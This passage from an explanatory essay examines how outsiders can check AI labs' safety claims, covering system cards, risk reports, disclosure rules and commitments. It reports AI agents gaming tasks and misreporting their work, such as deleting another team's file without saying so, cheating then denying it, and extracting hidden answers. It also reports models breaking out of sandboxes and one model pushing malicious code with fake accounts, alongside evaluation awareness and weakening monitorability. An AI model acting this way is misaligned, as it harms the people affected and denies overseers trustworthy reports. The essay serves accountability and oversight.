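| Exclusions | Assumptions in the Security Target and the level of attacker | The buyer faces attackers or conditions that the evaluation assumed away |

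A certificate can lose most of its value because of what the evaluation excluded. Janovsky and colleagues cite an analysis of a certified version of Windows from 2004. The Windows evaluation assumed that users were well managed and had no hostile intentions. A company that connected that version to the internet could not rely on either assumption.

Installing a security update may mean leaving the certified version of a product, while skipping it may mean running a product with a known flaw. Makers can get small changes approved without a full new evaluation, but Patel notes that attackers move faster than this process. Janovsky and colleagues found several makers who argued that a newly discovered flaw lay outside the scope of the evaluation and gave their reasons in a confidential report.

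The tests are the hardest of the five to find out about. A Protection Profile lists the prescribed tests, but most of the detail about how far the laboratory searched for other flaws is in the confidential report. Patel suggests that certificates could state, in machine-readable form, how deeply the laboratory tested each function, but doubts whether buyers would use the extra information.

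## What AI labs claim and what outsiders can check

A certified chip has at least been evaluated by someone other than its maker. Most public data on the safety of AI models, however, comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) (in Ukrainian, "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than their competitors"). Anyone checking a lab's claims therefore has to start with the lab's documents.

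### The documents

A safety framework is a lab's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and the level at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks are promises about how the company will behave, and readers can learn little from them about any one model.

AI labs publish a system card when they release a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, its safeguards, and OpenAI's internal use of the model. Cards can be very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

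In a risk report, a lab argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its argument about misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions, rests on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to conceal strong abilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered enough threats. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models notice they are being tested more often than the company believes.

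Incident disclosures describe something that has already gone wrong, such as a model getting into a computer system without permission.

A single document often mixes statements that anyone can test with others that outsiders have to take on trust.

| Document | What anyone with an account can check | What takes an invitation | What outsiders usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Whether the lab published the results it promised | Whether the lab ran the tests as it described them | Whether managers would really hold back a profitable model |
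| System card | How the released model behaves | How the model behaves before release or without its safeguards | How the model behaves in the lab's own internal work |
| Risk report or safety case | Whether the argument is consistent | Whether some of the evidence holds up | Whether the overall verdict is right |
| Incident disclosure | Whether a named victim gives the same account | Whether the lab's records match its account | Whether the list is complete |

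### With an ordinary account

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older Claude model answers it instead.

In July, some users were sure that Fable 5 had got worse. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking firm found the cause in a day. The model had not changed, but its safeguards were passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. paddo describes this as happening quietly, which is a little unfair, since Anthropic had said at launch that an older model would answer some queries, in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The firm could settle the matter with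 ordinary access because the dispute was about how the public product behaved. But a tester who didn't know about the arrangement could easily have published results for the wrong model.

Outsiders can also compare models from different labs. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test looks for reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats to complete its task. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

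OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so these rates don't measure how often the agents cheat in everyday work. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too wide to be luck. But Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the difference between Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol, which had a rate of 1.1 per cent, may come down to very few runs.

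Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of the data labs use to train new models. This is a good reason for secrecy, because a model that had already seen the questions could pass the way memory modules passed tests that used known attacks. But the secrecy also means that readers can't repeat the test and have to trust Gray Swan's account of it.

Independent testers still get past misuse safeguards that developers considered strong, though most of their attempts now fail. Getting past these safeguards may now take them several hours instead of minutes, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

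Ordinary users also report misbehaving agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 such complaints from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. The project warns that the reports are unverified. Researchers can use them to spot new kinds of problems, but not to estimate how common those problems are, because people seldom post about tasks that went well.

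### By invitation

In June, the non-profit research group METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails and let it read the model's raw reasoning (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), neither of which ordinary customers get.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden material that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

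| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

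METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its independent opinion depended partly on the lab's own figures. OpenAI could also have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR says the company's review changed none of them. Even so, METR usefully told the public that a single headline number for this model would have meant very little.

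The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, also tests models before their release. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models ran with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The results therefore show what the models can do, but UK AISI warns that they don't reflect performance in public use. An account holder can test a model only with its safeguards on. A claim that a model is safe to release usually depends on both its abilities and its safeguards, so neither tester can check the whole claim alone.

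Outsiders also need special access to check one of Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to let a model act without affecting anything outside. It then counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

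Models would rarely escape a sound sandbox, so using a weakened one makes it easier to compare them. But because the sandbox was weakened, the 3.1 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5.2 would break out in normal use. An outsider would need Anthropic's scenarios and access to Mythos to repeat the measurement. Fable would be a poor substitute because its safeguards might pass the task to an older model.

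### On the lab's word

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low. Unlike the sandbox figure, this rating is a judgement based on many pieces of evidence. The wording has changed several times since the summer. The card for Mythos 5 listed the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, 16 days after release. In September, after several incidents had come to light, Anthropic rated the risk for Mythos 5.1 as "low".

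To Anthropic's credit, the September change suggests that bad news can change the rating. But in June, an outsider could not have tested which of the two ratings was correct.

Outside reviewers can find gaps in a report's reasoning from the document alone, but they have to take the underlying evidence as given. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They relied solely on the August report itself and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They expect to work under different terms in future.

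Based on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the misalignment risk was still low. In biology, teams of experts had used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision too, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, a reader can't tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

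Figures from a lab's internal monitoring are also hard to check. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took one kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). That could still be almost 100 per million, and it includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

Readers of incident disclosures can't see what the disclosures leave out. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

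That search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the overlooked records in August while assembling material to share with METR, an outside organization. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The number of incidents a lab discloses is a poor measure of how its models behave, because a lab that searches harder or publishes more will disclose more incidents.

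### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability may behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model anyone can download. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity that could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The classifiers also correctly identified existing safety tests, which suggests that the model already represented those tests as artificial.

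A model can recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. But the model disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A tester who relied on what the model wrote would have thought that it recognised tests less often than its predecessor did.

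Later models have raised the subject much more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The model could have considered this without believing it. A cautious model might also raise the possibility during real work, so the figure would be more informative beside the same measurement from ordinary use.

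Anthropic's own measurement comes closer to showing an effect. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

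Suppose a lab runs 100 tests, and the model suspects it is being tested in 96 of them and misbehaves in three. If all three failures are among the four runs where it suspected nothing, its failure rate in those runs is 75 per cent. If none of them are, the rate is zero. The lab could truthfully report an overall failure rate of 3 per cent in either case. Readers would learn much more if the lab reported the two groups separately, though they still couldn't be sure that suspicion explained any difference, because four runs is a very small sample and those runs might differ from the others in other ways.

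In a testing accident in July 2026, Mythos 5 wrongly treated real people as part of a test. UK AISI had given the model a cybersecurity challenge with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

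Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the challenge in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

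Good behaviour in a test is more ambiguous. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either or both could explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in Anthropic's sandbox test.

METR found the open cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Five months later, another OpenAI model came top of Gray Swan's list. This may well reflect a real improvement, but the score alone can't rule out that the model learned to avoid detection.

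Testers can miss cheating too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. UK AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because its monitoring program may overlook some cases. The problem may be growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

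### How far the comparison with hardware holds

The hardware cases make AI labs' claims look easier to check than they are, partly because a memory module from 2018 still works as it did when it left the factory. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so it would replace its model several times during a study as long as VUSec's.

A lab can also change the safeguards around a model in ways that outsiders can't easily assess. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The company may have removed only false alarms, but earlier outside tests of Fable's safeguards can't show whether it did, because they covered a different set of safeguards.

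Outside testers also have less secure access. A US export-control directive made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable on 12 June, three days after their release, and Fable did not return until July. Anyone testing them from outside had to stop for reasons unrelated to their work. Testers can also lose their accounts. For models that a lab keeps for its own staff, they depend on documents such as Anthropic's risk report, which has notes on its coverage of unreleased models.

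Publishing the design would also achieve less for an AI model than for a cipher. The weakness of the radio cipher TEA1 was visible in its specification, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and even its developers can't determine it from the design. Outsiders with every technical document would still have to run tests, and the model might detect that it was being tested.

Disclosure can also be more dangerous for AI models than for memory chips. The layout of rows in a memory chip is useful mainly to people who attack or protect memory. Details of what a model can do in biology, or where its safeguards are weak, might help someone harm people who have never used the product. A lab therefore has a stronger reason to redact than the memory makers had, but that reason doesn't cover everything it might prefer to withhold. Anthropic published its graders' estimate of 15 working days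 without revealing the biology, and it could publish a threshold in the same form.

In other respects, the problem is easier than the hardware comparison suggests. A lab can repair its service for every user at once, and Anthropic revised one set of Fable 5's safeguards within days of release. Reporting a flaw to a lab can therefore protect people much sooner than reporting one to a memory maker. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are more like memory chips. Nobody can recall them, but outsiders can keep testing the same version for as long as they like.

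A lab can also see who is probing its service and stop them. In Swire's model, this favours secrecy. Suppose a safeguard fails at random in 2 per cent of attempts. The chance of getting past it at least once is about 18 per cent in ten attempts and 87 per cent in a hundred. Closing an account after ten attempts keeps the chance at the lower figure, unless the person opens another account. But honest testers also need many attempts, and to the lab they may look just like attackers.

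Labs also keep records that memory makers never had. If someone corrupts data on a customer's laptop, the maker of its memory has no log of what happened. Anthropic could search 481 million records for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. An outsider with access to such records could check a lab's claims about what its models have already done, as well as testing what they do now.

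## What labs would have to publish

Access to a lab's records helps an outsider only if the lab has made a claim specific enough to check. "Our safeguards make misuse unlikely" is too vague, because it doesn't define misuse or put a number on "unlikely". The lab behind Heron, the invented chatbot that seldom writes phishing emails, could make that claim specific by adding details it would already have if it had run a serious test.

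### Rewriting a vague claim

Every figure and date in this version is invented.

| Detail | What Heron's lab would publish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 3.1 in the phone app, with the safeguards in use on 5 October 2026 |
| Harm | A phishing email that imitates a real bank and that two of three graders consider good enough to send |
| Threat model | One person with an ordinary account, a written description of the safeguards and two hours to try; the lab does not close the account |
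| Threshold | Fewer than 5 per cent of trials succeed (the lab set this before testing) |
| Test effort | 800 hours: 40 testers, each with ten two-hour trials |
| Raw counts | The safeguards held in 394 of 400 trials and failed in 6 |
| Uncertainty | A failure rate of 1.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.2 per cent |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the lab changes the model or its safeguards |

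The testers had a description of the safeguards, so the result covers attackers who know how the protection works. The whole confidence interval lies below 5 per cent, which supports the claim. To promise 2 per cent, the lab would need more trials, because the true rate could easily be higher than that even though the measured rate was 1.5 per cent.

The interval treats the 400 trials as independent, although they came from only 40 people. If six testers each succeeded once, the safeguards probably fail occasionally for many people. If one tester succeeded in six out of ten trials and nobody else did, Heron offers little protection against anyone equally skilled. The totals are the same in both cases, so the lab should also publish each tester's count, without names.

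The expiry date matters because labs change their products often. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically once an important assumption no longer holds. This rule would stop Heron's lab from citing its October test to support safeguards it introduced in December.

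Labs already have a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A model report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline but can't show whether labs follow the standard now. A high score wouldn't mean that a model was safe. A lab could earn full marks for clearly describing a weak test, though readers would at least see that the test was weak.

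### Three levels of access

Publishing everything would be reckless, and Brundage and colleagues accept that labs have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential. They suggest the public could get a summary or redacted report while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one. Giving vetted testers a level of access between these two would let people outside both the company and the government check details that the public can't see.

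| Who gets access | What Heron's lab would share |
|---|---|
| The public | The rewritten claim, the scoring rules, the count for each tester, past incidents and a list of everything the lab has withheld |
| Vetted testers | Transcripts of the six failures, the design of the safeguards and a version of Heron with the safeguards switched off |
| Government | Unrepaired flaws that Heron has found in other companies' products, and results that could help someone cause mass harm |

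Swire's comparison of attackers and defenders gives a reasonable rule for sorting these. A lab should restrict a detail only if publishing it would help attackers more than it would help everyone else, and then only as far as necessary. Avoiding embarrassment doesn't justify a restriction. The vetted testers must be free to tell the public if they think the summary is misleading. Otherwise the middle level would only increase the number of people who know about a problem but can't disclose it.

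Readers can judge a redaction better if they know roughly what is missing. An entry in Heron's list of omissions might read: "We left out twelve pages of transcripts of six successful attempts because readers could repeat the attempts. Two outside testers have seen the pages. We will publish them after the repair, and no later than 31 March 2027." This doesn't reveal how the attempts worked, but a journalist can ask for the pages in April and ask the two testers whether the reason was genuine.

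### Proving that a hidden document has not changed

A lab could still rewrite those twelve pages before publishing them. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice recover the file from its fingerprint or find another file with the same fingerprint.

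Heron's lab would follow these steps:

1. It finishes the document and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It publishes the fingerprint, with the date and a title for the document.
3. When the reason for secrecy has passed, it publishes the document, including the random string.
4. Anyone can then run the formula on the document and compare the result with the old fingerprint.

The random string stops readers from guessing the file's contents. If the file held only the sentence "The safeguards failed in 6 of 400 trials", a reader could compute the fingerprints for all 401 possible results and see which one matched.

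Anthropic has used commitments in this way. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of apparently serious flaws in other people's software. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so the company could not safely describe them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published fingerprints of documents about several of the flaws and promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. One fingerprint is of a document about a flaw in the kind of program that cloud companies use to isolate customers from one another.

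Once Anthropic publishes a document that matches a fingerprint, readers can be sure the company had written the document before it published the fingerprint. They still have to check whether the document is correct, and a handful of fingerprints provides little evidence about thousands of other flaws. For those, Carlini and colleagues report that outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

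A dishonest lab could also publish the fingerprints of ten test plans and later reveal only the one whose test went well. To prevent this, labs would have to number their fingerprints, set a date for revealing each plan, and explain any plan they fail to reveal.

By March 2026, Google had designed an algorithm with which a future quantum computer could break a common form of encryption, using far fewer resources than experts had expected. To support this claim without revealing the algorithm, it published a zero-knowledge proof that month, which shows that someone has a solution without disclosing it. As Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon found that the same method could "prove" false claims. Google and its colleagues corrected the fault in April. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.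 Because Google had published the proof, outside researchers were able to find a fault in the method meant to keep the algorithm secret.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They said that there was no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards that the US standards institute NIST has issued to resist future quantum computers.

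That assurance is a safety claim, but it lacks nearly everything in Heron's rewritten claim. Readers don't know which products it covers, how much weaker the encryption is or what an attacker would need.

Official statements three days earlier had done little to fill the gap. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agency's press release, which described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat". The advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.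 The two descriptions of the threat don't strictly contradict each other, but a company deciding how much to spend would draw different conclusions from them.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), then confirmed part of the story. He told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms.

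This is useful evidence because the NCSC sells no AI models and would damage its reputation by endorsing an imaginary weakness, so the announcement is very unlikely to be marketing. Whitehouse also made clear that the discovery was separate from less alarming research Anthropic had published that week, which many readers could have confused with it.

The public still has to trust the officials about how serious the weakness is. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but gave no figures outsiders could test. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It is unclear from Whitehouse's reported remarks whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or accepted an American assessment, so the two governments may not be independent sources.

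Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so is expensive, which suggests that they believe their own warning. The NCSC, however, kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. A bank choosing between those dates has no published measure of the weakness to guide it.

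Anthropic had been much more open about the other research, which concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. It showed the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and later published them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) has 21 members and advises on how to disclose such discoveries. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new quantum attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on NIST's standards. CIRG expected the attack to improve but recommended that organisations keep moving to those standards. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anyone with the expertise could check both assessments against the published mathematics.

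Openness did little harm in that case because nobody could use the attack, so it doesn't follow that the labs should have published the other weaknesses too. But they could have included fingerprints in the joint statement without naming an algorithm. Readers could then check after the migration what the labs had known in December and whether "no immediate threat" was a fair description.

The labs could also have used the middle level of access. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. How much work it would take to check the labs' claims depends on the kind of weakness. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, outsiders can verify a complete break very easily by running the code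 to see whether it recovers keys. A more modest speed-up may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to confirm that it proves what its writers claim. The public doesn't know which kind the labs found.

The choice of spokesman matters because the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it may benefit from weaknesses that other countries have not repaired. In a 7 December update, Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency had already shut down AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. If the report is correct, the NSA now controls both the details of the weaknesses and the search for more. Soghoian thinks such a ban is unwise and won't work.

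### What the rules require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act.

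| Rule | What reaches the public | What the company may withhold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the company's assessment of catastrophic risks | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including false statements, but nobody routinely repeats the tests |
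| RAISE Act | A safety framework | Trade secrets and details that could endanger the public, among others | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| EU code | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office receives the fuller documents, and outside evaluators test many models |

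California's rule on redactions is the most useful of these for an outsider. A developer that removes something from a published document must describe the kind of material and justify the removal, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the original text for five years. The rule is similar to Heron's list of omissions. If developers also had to publish a fingerprint of the full document, an investigator who obtained the original four years later could be sure that nobody had edited it since.

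Incident reports are less useful to the public because they go to officials. California will release only anonymous, combined information once a year, so readers won't learn which lab had which incident. New York's shorter deadline should bring warnings to officials sooner, though the first reports may contain less. Neither deadline helps with an incident that the lab hasn't noticed, such as the January break-in that Anthropic overlooked until August.

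None of the three rules makes a lab publish the hours, raw counts and expiry date in Heron's claim. A company could give California an accurate summary that readers couldn't test. Neither state makes developers hire an outside auditor. The podcast summary for Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, lists as topics the weaknesses in both state laws and the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations deception-proof. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A regulator that only reads a company's documents would have little chance of catching something similar in an AI model.

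### How long to keep a flaw secret

In software, people who find a flaw in someone else's product commonly give the maker 90 days before publishing it, as Google's Project Zero does. Anthropic allows up to 45 more days for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Either deadline usually gives a company enough time to write and release a patch.

AI strains this arrangement by finding so many flaws at once. Anthropic's reviewers confirm the most severe ones before reporting them, to avoid flooding the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. The 135 days begin only when a flaw is reported, which may be long after it is found. Readers also need the date of each report to tell whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

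A fixed 90-day disclosure deadline makes little sense for hardware that nobody can patch after the sale. A better deadline would depend on when owners can protect themselves in some other way, such as by refreshing memory more often. Midnight Blue's long period of private warnings about TETRA gave radio users time to protect themselves.

A ninety-day waiting period may be far too long for a safeguard that a lab can replace on its own servers within days. A harmful behavior learned in training may take much longer to remove. For an open-weight model, a waiting period can at least give companies that use it time to add their own protections.

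Project Zero now names the affected product early and withholds only the technical details, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not named even the affected algorithms. They have a reasonable argument, because nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics, and naming the algorithms would show every rival with a strong model where to search. But their statement sets no date for releasing more. They could have promised to review the secrecy in mid-2027, when they expect to have moved their own systems, and to explain any decision to extend it.

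### Trade secrets, danger and cost

Publishing a claim as detailed as Heron's would help competitors very little, since it describes the test and its result but not how the safeguards work. The lab can share its testing methods, which may have been expensive to develop, only with vetted testers. Labs have more reason to worry that customers will see six failures at Heron's lab and none at a rival that publishes nothing. An honest lab would then lose business, as good sellers do in a market for lemons. Requiring every large lab to publish the same figures would address this.

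Raw counts can also be dangerous. Suppose Heron's safeguards failed in 6 of 400 trials for phishing emails and 60 of 400 for malicious software. If the lab published both numbers, criminals would know where to concentrate. The lab could reasonably delay the second figure until it had repaired the safeguard, provided that it told the government and published a fingerprint immediately. It would also need to set a deadline for publishing the figure, or the public might never see the worst results. Google's algorithm shows that secrecy may help only briefly. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

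Cost is easier to estimate. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, Heron's 800 hours of testing would cost $80,000. Repeating the test for 20 kinds of harm and four releases a year would cost $6.4 million. That is 1.3 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the main duties of the two state laws cover. The largest labs could easily afford this, but a small start-up could not. A lab could save money by running the full test only for the most serious harms and replaying old attacks after minor updates, as long as it stated which kind of test supported each claim.

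Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise, and the same could happen to published claims. A lab could spend its 800 hours testing for a harm that it already knew its model would refuse to help with. Publishing a list of the harms it had considered but not tested would take almost no effort and would make this choice much harder to hide.

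## Letting independent testers into the labs

When a lab lists the harms it didn't test for, readers still don't know what those tests would have found. Finding out requires an outsider who can use the lab's unreleased models and read its internal records. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators. Contracts determine what these evaluators may see and, more importantly for everyone else, what they may publish.

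### Tests that needed the lab's approval

Before that, an outside organisation usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. OpenAI explained the arrangement in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and printed excerpts from its contracts. Testers had to submit their publications to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". Anything an unreleased model produced was confidential, and so were the contract terms, so a tester who found the terms too strict could not freely tell readers why.

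OpenAI wanted the review to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. METR and Apollo Research both published reports after going through it. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, though some declined, and never tied payment to the results. But readers saw only the reports that OpenAI approved. As with the passing test results a memory maker publishes, nobody can tell how far to trust these reports without knowing how many the company has blocked.

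METR (2026) notes at the top of its June summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary before publication. OpenAI required this even though it had given METR fairly generous access and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. Lawyers may be needed to spot trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff should have a say, since part of their job is to protect the company's reputation.

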